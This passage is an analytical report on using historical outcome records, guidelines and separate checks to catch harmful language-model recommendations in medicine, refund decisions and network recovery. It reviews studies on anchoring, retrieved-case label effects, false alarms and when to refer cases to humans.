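A historical check can expose bad advice only if the records contain similar cases in which people acted differently, and enough recorded outcomes to show that the difference mattered. No published study seems to have measured how often such a check catches a language model's mistakes. To measure this, researchers would have to run the check on recommendations whose quality they already knew and count both catches and false alarms. The entries in the table below are therefore judgements based on how the check works.

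| Error in the advice | Can past outcomes reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Acting when waiting would do as well | Usually, if many similar people waited |
| Misjudging how common a harm is | Usually, if the records include the harm |
| Advice that suits most people but not this subgroup | Sometimes, if the subgroup is large and the search can identify it |
| Advice that doesn't suit local conditions | Usually, if the records are local |
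| Repeating a clinician's mistaken suggestion | Sometimes, if the search ignores the suggestion |
| Wrong facts about the present case | Only if the search gets the facts from another source |
| A mistake that earlier doctors also made | Only if some doctors did otherwise |
| A rare disaster | Rarely |
| A harm nobody recorded | No |
| An action with no precedent | No |

### Unnecessary action

If a model recommends treatment and similar patients who waited did just as well, the treatment was probably unnecessary. Showing this takes many cases. Even if exactly 10% of patients in both the treated and untreated groups developed complications, each group would need about 1,700 patients before the 95% interval excluded a benefit of two percentage points. Patients who waited can also be hard to find, because doctors often don't record a decision to do nothing.

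Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, measured how often models recommend needless action in education, where the mistake wastes a tutor's time but injures nobody. The study used records of 800 Open University students at four points in their courses. On day 56, GPT-4o received a structured summary of each student's progress and recommended some action, such as a call from a tutor, for 73% of the students. By a standard Atkinson built with hindsight, 70.1% needed no action, so GPT-4o must have recommended action for more than three in five of those who needed none.

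Hindsight affects the standard through each student's final result, but only in some cases. Students need no action if they eventually pass, score at least 60 and submit work no more than three days late. For the others, a low score, little online activity, late work, or a heavy course load after repeated attempts triggers a particular action, and the rest need none. The final result can therefore change the verdict only for students who meet the score and lateness conditions and also have either a score below 65 with little online activity, or a heavy course load after repeated attempts. For example, a student with a score of 55, moderate online activity and work five days late needs no action even if they fail, and a student with a score of 38 needs a tutor's call even if they pass.

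The standard doesn't measure whether a tutor's call helps. The result therefore shows only that GPT-4o's recommendations differed from a set of thresholds it had not been given, not that it recommended action where waiting did as well. A historical check would need records of which students tutors had contacted, and would have to compare them with similar students whom nobody contacted.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on day 56 as 89.8%. But 70% of students needed no action, and if GPT-4o recommended none for only about 27%, its accuracy could not have been above about 57%. The text elsewhere gives 51.9%, which is at least possible. The tendency to recommend action too often also depended heavily on the instructions. Another GPT-4o setup recommended action 28 percentage points too often on day 56, but after Atkinson told it that most students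 need no help and added examples, it recommended action about 6 points too rarely. Atkinson runs the company that develops the rival system in the study.

The evidence of the same tendency is somewhat better in medicine. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, all now old, whether patients in written cases should look after themselves at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. The standard for judging answers was the majority vote of three physicians, so it reflects opinion, not outcomes. It also favours the physicians, because they helped to set it. When three people vote yes or no, at least two agree with the majority, so their average score cannot fall below two-thirds.

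### Frequencies, subgroups and local conditions

The frequency of a harm may be the easiest thing to check, because it requires only a count. Suppose a model calls bleeding a "rare" side effect of a drug, and the doctor takes this to mean about 1%. If 24 of 400 comparable patients on the drug bled, the rate was 6%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 9%. The doctor would then know that "rare" was misleading.

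*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that when language models put probabilities into words, their wording was generally consistent but did not match the numbers well, especially when they described uncertainty. Supplying a statistical estimate did not solve the problem. A check should therefore show the doctor the figures themselves, not a model's paraphrase. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses a sensible minimum standard for models that give numbers, comparing their forecasts with a constant forecast equal to the average rate in past records. If a model's probabilities are less accurate than that, a doctor would do better to use the average.

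Harm limited to a subgroup is harder to detect. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate from 20% to 16% on average, but raises it from 20% to 30% in the tenth of patients who have kidney failure. With 1,000 past cases split evenly between treatment and no treatment, each group has only about 50 patients with kidney failure. The expected difference in their death rates is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the check could easily miss the harm. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to about 5, and the harm would probably be clear. Either way, someone has to know that kidney function matters. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) argues that nobody can hope to estimate the true effect for every patient, and suggests withholding a recommendation when it is very uncertain which treatment is better.

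Advice can also be wrong for a particular hospital. In *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) trained a program on records from the University of California's San Diego hospitals. It estimates whether intensive-care patients will need a breathing tube under each of two gentler kinds of breathing support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its ability to rank patients by risk scored 0.820 in San Diego but 0.630 on 169 patients in Irvine. Retraining it on a quarter of the Irvine patients raised the Irvine score to 0.727. The San Diego score included patients the program had learned from, which may explain part of the original gap. Still, a check that relies on another hospital's records could go wrong in the same way, so there is good reason to use local records when there are enough of them.

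### Mistakes that start with the clinician

A language model may give bad advice because a doctor has suggested it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

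- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's possible diagnoses and next steps, including the correct diagnosis.
- It instead received a misleading list, which left out the correct diagnosis and contained next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

Although the models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, the expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

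Clinicians judged 246 of the misleading next steps potentially harmful, including 27 that could cause or hasten death. The table gives the average share of these steps that a configuration repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

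The middle column overstates the problem, because it counts even a single repetition and a model might have suggested some of these steps anyway. Adding the misleading list to the case increased the share of harmful steps in an average answer by 34 percentage points for GPT-4o, about 5 or 6 points for the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering, and at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. These models are all out of date now, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

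Lopez and colleagues suggest keeping only the steps that a model repeats in more than half of its answers. This removed most of the harmful steps, along with about a fifth of the helpful ones. It would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

A historical check could catch a consistent mistake, provided the search does not depend on the clinician's suggestion. Suppose a patient's symptoms and test results fit two diseases, and 60% of similar past patients had disease A while 40% had disease B. The doctor is sure that the patient has A, and the model agrees and recommends steroids. In A, steroids lower the death rate from 10% to 5%, but in B they raise it from 15% to 30%. If doctors used steroids equally often in both diseases, a search based on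 symptoms and test results would find these death rates:

with steroids: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

without steroids: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%.

The check would count against the recommendation. But if the search used the doctor's diagnosis, it would retrieve only patients with A. The check would then compare 5% with 10%, and the mistake would pass.

The clinician's error can enter the search in less obvious ways too. A doctor who never suspected B may not have ordered the test that would reveal it. A language model that has read the doctor's notes may build the doctor's assumption into the database query. It would be safer to search on symptoms and measurements that staff recorded before anyone settled on a diagnosis. Even then, a check might have helped little in many of the journal's cases, because they are often unusual and may have few comparable patients.

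The wording of a case can also affect a model's recommendation. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or to make the patient sound more emphatic or less certain. On cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' changed by less than one point. A check that searches on recorded measurements would give the same result whatever the patient's tone.

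### Errors that the records hide

A wrong fact about the patient can corrupt both the advice and the check. Suppose a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys are failing, but the model misreads the result as normal and recommends a full dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys. If the search for past cases takes the patient's details from the model's summary, it will retrieve past patients with healthy kidneys who did well on that dose. If software takes the result directly from the laboratory system, the search will retrieve past patients with failing kidneys and may reveal the danger. Using the laboratory's record doesn't help if the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples.

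Models can also share doctors' habits. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 doctors had answered in 2017, and told the models to answer as doctors following that year's standards. The survey asked which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, respondents would discuss with two hypothetical patients. The models' priorities were close to the doctors', with an average rank correlation of 0.83, though some of the resemblance may have come from the instructions. But when time was short, 38% of the doctors were likely to discuss diet, exercise or weight, compared with only 8.8% of the simulated doctors.

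Past outcomes could still show the value of lifestyle advice, because some doctors gave it, but only if the records followed patients for long enough. Outcomes could not reveal a mistake that every doctor made. Even with such records, nobody would think to check the lifestyle advice here, because the check tests what the model proposes and the model left that advice out. In the Kenyan clinics, 31.6% of the harmful recommendations omitted an important possible diagnosis, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026).

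The Kenyan study also illustrates how a check against past cases can miss rare but serious harm. Clinicians adopted 67 of the recommendations that the panel judged harmful, but follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The panel may have been too strict, or the patients may have been lucky. By the rule of three, no harm among 67 patients is consistent with a true risk of up to about 4.5%. If these were the only similar cases on file, a check would have found nothing wrong with the advice.

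A check cannot find harms that nobody recorded, however many cases it has. The San Diego program compares treatments by how often patients go on to need a breathing tube. If a treatment caused painful sores where a mask pressed on the face, the comparison would miss them. The check also has to abstain when an action has no precedent.

### What guidelines can catch

Written guidelines can warn of some dangers that past outcomes don't show. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, *Critical Care*, 2025) used both sources. It covered 1,261 intensive-care stays in San Diego by patients at high risk of needing a breathing tube. Doctors had first given these patients either high-flow oxygen through the nose or non-invasive ventilation, which pushes air into the lungs, usually through a mask.

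1. The San Diego program estimated each patient's chance of needing a breathing tube under both treatments, and proposed the one with the lower chance.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model, received the proposal and the program's main reasons for it. It also received summaries of two guidelines, recent measurements and up to three days of clinical notes.
3. The language model recommended the mask, nasal oxygen or either.

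A historical check reverses these two roles.

Among patients for whom the final recommendation was nasal oxygen, 46 of the 188 who received it later needed a breathing tube (24%), compared with 9 of the 17 who received the mask instead (53%). This is weak evidence that the system gives good advice, because the mask group was small and, after adjustment for age, illness and severity, the uncertainty interval narrowly included no difference. The program had also learned from most of these patients' outcomes before it made recommendations for them. As in the liver cancer study, patients whose treatment matched the advice may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

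The guideline step brought the recommendations closer to what doctors had done. 68% of patients had received nasal oxygen when the program alone preferred it, compared with 92% when the language model made the final choice. The doctors may have been following the same guidelines, and the language model may also have picked up their plans from the notes, much as the models in the clinician-steering study picked up suggestions.

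Three intensive-care physicians then reviewed 20 varied cases, including some in which the program and the language model disagreed. The final recommendation agreed with the guidelines in 19 cases, but the physicians' overall verdict supported it in only 13. In six cases the language model had wrong or missing information about the patient. It also missed possible reasons to avoid a mask, such as vomiting blood or confusion. Lu and colleagues had deliberately left doctors to assess those dangers at the bedside, because the records often don't show them in time.

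A rule against using a mask on someone who is vomiting blood could catch that error even if no hospital had ever made it. Checking past outcomes would probably miss it, because doctors already avoid using masks on such patients. A guideline can also draw on trials of a treatment that the hospital has never used.

Past outcomes are more useful where guidelines make no recommendation or are too general. For example, the 2017 guideline on masks made no recommendation for asthma, and many patients have several conditions that call for different treatments. A search can look for past patients with the same combination of conditions and compare their outcomes. It could also show that a recommended treatment works badly in one hospital, perhaps because too few nurses are available at night to watch patients on masks. Wrong facts about the patient undermine checks against guidelines and checks against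 past outcomes equally.

Guideline checks can introduce errors. The rules in the *Critical Care* study listed a weakened immune system as a reason to use a mask, although Lu and colleagues say in their other paper that a 2022 update removed that recommendation. Newer language models are not always better at recognising guidelines. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-5 did slightly worse at this than the older GPT-4o.

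Two models can also apply the same guideline very differently. In a conference abstract, Schmid and colleagues describe asking GPT-4o and Llama 4 to revise ventilator settings for 11,228 patients. The guideline called for breaths of 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, and the median recommendation from each model was 6.0. But for patients whose blood was too acidic, GPT-4o increased the volume by a median of 0.15 millilitres per kilogram and Llama 4 by 5.3, almost as much as a full breath under the guideline.

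## What happens when the model itself sees the past cases

An organisation can put similar past cases into the prompt, the text a language model reads before answering, so that the model draws on them. The driving framework described earlier does this. In a historical check, by contrast, the organisation withholds the cases until the model has made its recommendation, and a separate procedure then compares the recommendation with the cases.

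### Why a check has to be separate

Putting past cases in the prompt lets the model use details that nobody defined as searchable features, such as a note that a patient kept pulling off a breathing mask. It may also help the model make a better recommendation in the first place, whereas a check can only flag a bad one. It also takes less work than a check, because nobody has to define a comparator or an outcome.

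The drawback is that the cases helped to produce the answer, so their agreement with it no longer confirms anything. Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check a drug before giving it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these checks range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, and cites an earlier review that found insufficient evidence that a second check reduces errors.

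Language models are also influenced by earlier verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, all now old, to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen low earlier score, seven of the eight models scored the text lower on average. In a separate classification task, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and reversed about 10% of correct judgements. A language model used for any step of a check, such as deciding whether an old case is comparable, should therefore not see the first model's arguments or confidence.

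A separate procedure can still be inaccurate. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of deciding invented credit card applications from ten past cases. In the first, GPT-4o made the decision from a single prompt containing all the information. In the second, the separate procedure, GPT-4o only judged which past cases were relevant and what they contained, and fixed rules then produced the decision. For applications with all ten possible factors, such as a low income or a late payment, the rules were right at least 96% of the time and the single prompt at most 80%. With six factors, the rules were right at most 46% of the time, because few past cases were relevant and GPT-4o accepted too many irrelevant ones. The single prompt was right at least 54% of the time. The same rules also defined the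 correct answers, which favoured the separate procedure.

A hospital could show the model past cases and then check its answer, but using the same cases for both is risky. Suppose biased records make a harmful treatment look good for 5% of patients. A model that has not seen the records recommends it to 10% of them, and a model that has seen them recommends it to 80%. The check relies on the same records, so it approves every time. For everyone else, seeing the cases halves the model's error rate from 10% to 5%, and the check catches 60% of the errors. Among 10,000 patients, the number of bad recommendations that get through is

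without cases in the prompt: 50 + 380 = 430

with cases in the prompt: 400 + 190 = 590.

If the records were misleading for only 2% of patients, the totals would be 412 and 356, and showing the model the cases would be the better choice. The hospital usually doesn't know how often its records are misleading.

### Changing only the decisions, or only the facts

Yao and colleagues measured how much cases in the prompt influence a model's decisions, and which part of a case is responsible. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and similar claims, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one to three of four trial decisions. For each one, they wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval under the policy and three whose facts called for denial.

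The model then decided each request after seeing three near-copies of it. The researchers labelled all three copies APPROVE, labelled all three DENY, or left the decisions out. The policy and the request were the same in all three conditions. The table gives the percentage of requests that DeepSeek approved.

| Recorded decision on the three past cases | Facts called for approval | Facts called for denial |
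|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| None shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| DENY | 6.4 | 32.1 |

The label effect is the change when DENY becomes APPROVE, averaged over the two columns:

½ × [ (40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1) ] = 39.1 percentage points.

Its 95% interval runs from 28.7 to 49.0, and it was positive under all nine policies.

Instructions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A warning that past decisions "may have been recorded wrongly" cut it from 39.0 to 21.8 points in a separate run. Telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions at all cut it only to 29.1. With six fictional policies, letting the model reason in writing before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

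The cases had to resemble the request closely. With near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect was 6.3 points and could have been due to chance. In practice, though, search software looks for close matches. Yao and colleagues put all their near-copies in a store and let a keyword search choose three for each request. Reversing every stored decision then moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store held no copies of the request itself.

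### The hot-water request

Surprisingly, when DeepSeek saw past cases without their decisions (the middle row of the table), it approved the new request less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. Its approval rate with no past cases, 51.5%, fell between the two.

For example, a guest rents an apartment for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports it with a video on the first day and stays in the apartment. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work, but not minor inconveniences, so either granting or denying the guest's request is defensible.

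Three of the cases deserved denial. In one, a shower head sprayed slightly to one side. In another, the guests had used up the hot water themselves by leaving a tap running. In the third, the guest had complained three weeks after leaving, with no evidence. The other three deserved approval. The host had cancelled the day before in one, there was no hot water in winter in another, and there was no running water in the third.

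| Past cases shown | Approvals in six decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Deserved denial, labelled DENY | 0 |
| Deserved denial, labelled APPROVE | 6 |
| Deserved denial, no label | 6 |
| Deserved approval, no label | 0 |

DeepSeek judged having only ten minutes of hot water to be a serious fault when the comparison was a crooked shower head, giving the reason that a listed amenity was not working. When the comparison was an apartment with no water, it judged the same problem trivial and called it a minor inconvenience. Both reasons cite the policy correctly, so a supervisor who read either one would probably find it convincing.

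This contrast effect may be reasonable. Cases that clearly deserve approval show what the new request lacks, and a sensible person who saw them might judge the request the same way. Alternatively, extreme cases may raise the model's standard for approval. For DeepSeek, the effect was about 25 points both for requests that human judges would approve and for those they would deny, which fits either explanation.

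### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that differed from the request only on the rule that made it a close call. In the first set, a case might differ on another rule, as the cancelled booking does. The table gives both effects in percentage points. A negative contrast effect means that the model approved less often when shown unlabelled cases that deserved approval than when shown ones that deserved denial. A † marks figures that chance could explain.

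| Model | Label effect, first set | Label effect, second set | Contrast effect, first set | Contrast effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1† |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8† | +2.3† | −12.8 | −25.1 |
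| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1† | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4† | −3.6† | −19.0 | −40.5 |

The label effect was absent or slightly reversed in the largest Claude and GPT models. But the contrast effect appeared in all six Claude and GPT models, and with the second set it was strongest in Opus and Sol, so these results don't show that better models solve the problem. Even when the average label effect is near zero, labels can change approvals in both directions. With the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

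These shifts matter only if they make decisions worse. For 39 of the requests, three judges who had not written the materials agreed on whether to approve or deny. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with them 94.9% of the time. Adding retrieved cases with correct labels lowered its agreement by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7. So accurate and relevant past cases made decisions worse for the two models that seemed safest by the label effect. The judges' answers are only a rough standard, though, because the policy did not directly settle most of the requests they saw.

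### When past cases improve answers

Other studies found large benefits from retrieved cases. Chung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ARMED*, asked a small model which classes of drug a hospital patient would receive. They scored its list from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the recorded prescriptions. The model scored 0.29 with the patient's diagnoses and history alone, 0.45 with similar patients' admissions added, and 0.51 with a more selective search. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, found that past decisions raised a language model's accuracy on tasks such as moderating online content by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of five groups and communities.

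These results are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues, because the studies define a right answer differently. If the right answer is whatever doctors at a hospital prescribe or a community considers acceptable, past decisions are direct evidence of it. If the right answer comes from a written rule or from what happens to the patient, past decisions may be wrong, and a model that copies them will repeat the errors. The improvement in *ARMED* shows that the model learned to predict prescriptions, not that patients would do better on the prescriptions it predicts.

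Some evidence comes from tasks with a more objective answer. In *MED-COPILOT*, Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that similar cases raised one model's score on clinical exam questions from 86.8% to 91.4%, but only from 84.6% to 85.1% on a second exam. Half of their 36,000 cases were synthetic. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a library that included more than 150,000 patient records, and its accuracy in diagnosing common diseases rose from 18.8% to 24.0%. A model they trained to search the library reached 42.2%. With that system's help, doctors' accuracy on 150 real cases rose from 45.6% to 69.1%. The library also held disease descriptions and medical literature, so past cases account for only part of these gains.

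*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful medical test, and its results are less encouraging. Qwen3-8B, a small model, predicted whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. It read each patient's discharge summary, either alone or after the summaries and outcomes of five other patients. The held-out test covered 5,666 records, with 912 deaths.

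| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | Ranking of patients by risk | Share predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's summary alone | 75.1% | 0.858 | 36% |
| With five similar patients | 82.8% | 0.818 | 18% |
| With five random patients | 82.7% | 0.809 | 18% |

Showing the model similar past patients raised its accuracy by almost eight points, but showing it random patients worked just as well, and predicting that everyone would survive was more accurate still (83.6%). The model had been predicting death too often, and examples of any kind made it do so less. The ranking figure, which is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, fell slightly. A larger model from the same family also ranked patients worse with examples than without.

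Zhan and colleagues then examined why. With five similar patients in the prompt, the model's answer depended on how many of them had died almost as much as on its own reading of the patient's summary (standardised weights of 0.43 and 0.55). The share who died was informative, ranking patients with a score of 0.72 when used without a language model. But the model's reading of the summary had scored 0.86, so a weaker predictor partly replaced a stronger one.

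This also suggests when cases should help. An earlier study by Anil and colleagues, which Zhan and colleagues set out to replicate with different patients, found that similar cases improved a larger model's ranking of brain tumour patients from 0.742 to 0.813. The model's own reading was weaker there, so the cases had more to add. The same reasoning fits the refund requests, where DeepSeek was unsure and Sol was usually right on its own. DeepSeek's agreement with the human judges rose by 20.5 points when the three labels matched their answer and fell by 18.6 when the labels contradicted it. At those rates, labels would help DeepSeek on average if they were right for a share q of requests such that

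20.5 × q > 18.6 × (1 − q),

which means slightly under half. An average gain like this could still conceal serious harm in the requests with wrong labels.

### Before applying this to medicine or aviation

Refund decisions differ greatly from decisions in intensive care. The requests were deliberately close calls, and the labels were recorded decisions rather than outcomes. At least four things would need testing before anyone assumed that the label and contrast effects carry over to safety-critical decisions.

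1. *Outcomes in place of decisions.* "The patient died" may influence a model more than "DENY", or less. The results of Zhan and colleagues suggest that models do follow displayed outcomes, but their model forecast deaths and did not choose treatments.
2. *Clear cases.* A model that wavers over lukewarm showers may still refuse an obviously dangerous drug, whatever the past cases show. The researchers would need to include recommendations that every expert would accept or reject.
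3. *Real records.* Yao and colleagues wrote their near-copies themselves. Two real patients seldom differ in a single fact, and the label effect was much smaller for looser matches.
4. *More than two options.* A doctor chooses among drugs, doses and times, so the test would have to measure how far a dose moves and whether the change is dangerous.

Aviation has a further problem because its case files are one-sided. If a model follows the outcomes it sees, NASA's incident reports would lead it to recommend against almost any manoeuvre, whereas the driving framework's successful escapes would make almost any manoeuvre look safe.

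### An audit for operators

Yao and colleagues designed their experiment so that others could run it on their own model, rules and records, so an operator does not have to wait for those studies.

1. Find close calls by running the model several times on each request without past cases, and keep those it approves between 25% and 75% of the time.
2. For each one, write near-copies whose facts clearly call for approval, and others whose facts clearly call for denial.
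3. Show the same near-copies labelled APPROVE, labelled DENY and unlabelled. The differences give the label effect and the contrast effect.
4. Let the real search software choose the cases, then reverse the stored decisions and see how far the model's answers move.

The audit needs many requests. Three approvals in six decisions are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so one striking example is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues used 2,730 decisions for each Claude and GPT model. The audit also needs requests with trusted answers, because Sol became less accurate when it saw past cases even though it had no positive label effect. The medical study adds two useful comparisons: randomly chosen cases and an identically worded prompt with no cases. Without them, an operator could mistake a general shift in the model's answers for a benefit of showing it similar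 cases.

The ideal label effect is zero for a refund decided by written rules, but not in medicine, where outcomes are evidence and should change a recommendation somewhat. Suppose trial evidence for a 10% death rate carries about as much weight as data from 200 patients. Three more patients who all died would raise the estimate to 23/203, or 11.3%, and three who all survived would lower it to 20/203, or 9.9%. Switching all three outcomes between death and survival should therefore change the model's estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the estimate changes by 20 points, the model is giving three patients far too much weight, and the hospital would do better to keep the cases out of the prompt and use them only in a separate check.

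The operator should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, even if the new model is from the same family. For example, a hospital that replaced Claude Opus 5.5 with the smaller Haiku 5.5 might go from a model with no detectable label effect to one with an effect of about 30 points.

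## Deciding whether to accept, reject or refer a recommendation

A separate check might show that early norepinephrine was followed by 2 percentage points fewer deaths, with a 95% interval from 10 fewer to 6 more. The doctor still has to act despite this uncertainty. A hospital can turn estimates like this into consistent verdicts only if it decides beforehand how much extra risk it will tolerate and what to do when the evidence is too weak.

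### Three verdicts

Let D be the death rate under the proposed action minus the death rate under its alternative. Let h be the harm threshold, the largest increase the hospital will tolerate. A simple rule is to

- accept the action if the whole interval for D lies below h,
- reject it if the whole interval lies above h, and
- refer the case to a person if the interval includes h.

The rule uses the interval because a point estimate doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Suppose h is 2 percentage points, and 13% of patients died with the action compared with 10% without it. A rule based only on the estimated 3-point increase would reject the action regardless of the number of patients. With 30,000 patients in each group, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 3.5 points, so the check rejects the action. With 30 in each group, the interval runs from a 13-point decrease in the death rate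 to a 19-point increase, so the check refers the case.

The choice of h can determine whether the check accepts or refers an action. For the severely ill patient in the earlier example, the interval ran from 21 points fewer deaths to 1 point more, so the check would accept the action with h at 2 points but refer it with h at zero. For an action with severe side effects, a hospital might set h below zero, so that the check accepts the action only if there is evidence of a benefit. Many recommendations will need referral at any sensible h, because ruling out even a 2-point increase in deaths can take thousands of past cases.

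### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a language model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are harmful. The check flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the sound ones, and the hospital stops every action it flags. It then stops 40 harmful actions and 95 sound ones, and lets 10 harmful ones through. The check pays only if preventing one harm is worth more than 95/40, or about 2.4, wrongful stops. In general, the break-even value is

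f × (1 − q) / (s × q),

where q is the share of recommendations that are harmful, s the share of harmful ones that the check flags, and f the share of sound ones that it flags.

| Harmful recommendations per 1,000 | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 12.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 0.5 |

The same check therefore becomes harder to justify as language models improve, because it has fewer errors to catch and slightly more sound advice to interrupt. A false-alarm rate of 10% is plausible. The Stanford consultation team found false effects for 17% to 20% of unrelated drug-outcome pairs, and if half of those effects pointed towards harm, the false-alarm rate would be close to 10%.

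Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a check's usefulness. The check in this example is right 89.5% of the time, whereas one that approved everything would be right 95% of the time but catch none of the wrong recommendations.

A check that raises few false alarms can still miss most errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Such a check may well be worth running, since it stopped seven invalid plans for the one valid plan it rejected. But it missed 84% of the invalid plans, so anyone who took less care because a check was in place could end up worse off.

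Sending flagged cases to a reviewer reduces the number of wrongful stops. Suppose the reviewer upholds the flag for 90% of the harmful actions and releases 80% of the sound ones. The hospital then stops 36 harmful actions and 19 sound ones, and the break-even value falls from 2.4 to about 0.5. However, all 135 flagged cases need a review, and the patients have to wait for it.

### When waiting is dangerous

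Referral seems cautious when the evidence is weak, but patients can die while they wait. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients each receive a recommendation that the check cannot judge. For 950 of them the advice is sound, and lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15% if doctors act at once, or to 18% if they wait for a review. For the other 50, acting on it raises the risk to 30%, but a reviewer would catch every one of these errors. The expected numbers of deaths are

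act at once: 950 × 15% + 50 × 30% = 157.5

refer every case: 950 × 18% + 50 × 20% = 181

never act: 1,000 × 20% = 200.

Acting at once is best here, even though the reviewer is perfect. Referral would be better only if the delay raised the risk of death by less than about half a percentage point. But if 30% of the recommendations were harmful, referral would lead to fewer deaths than acting at once (186 compared with 195).

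The best default for handling a recommendation depends on how fast the situation is getting worse, how often the model is wrong and whether anyone can undo the action. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies the recovery of computer networks after cyberattacks. It notes that a few minutes' delay in containing ransomware may let it encrypt systems or spread. One of the paper's example plans disconnects an infected server, copies its hard drive as evidence, and then wipes the drive. A sensible default might be to disconnect the server at once but have a person decide whether to wipe the drive, because nobody can undo the wipe.

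### Calibrated abstention

Hammar and colleagues built a system that abstains when a language model's predictions disagree with each other:

1. The model proposes three actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each one.
2. The software calculates a consistency score from the three predictions.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the software chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery.
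4. Otherwise it abstains and gets feedback on that action, for example from an expert or a test on a virtual copy of the network. It adds the feedback to the prompt and asks the model for new proposals.

The consistency score is

λ = exp[ −(β/N) Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)² ],

where Tᵢ is the predicted time remaining after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, N is 3 and β is 0.9. The team set the threshold at 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 remaining steps score 1 and pass. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 score about 0.82, so the system abstains. A model that makes the same mistake three times will still pass.

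The team chose the threshold using example incidents. They collected 100 cases in which the system would have chosen a "hallucinated" action, which they define as one that does not shorten the expected recovery, and confirmed each by hand. They then ranked the cases by consistency score. To let through at most a share κ of hallucinated actions, the threshold has to be the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

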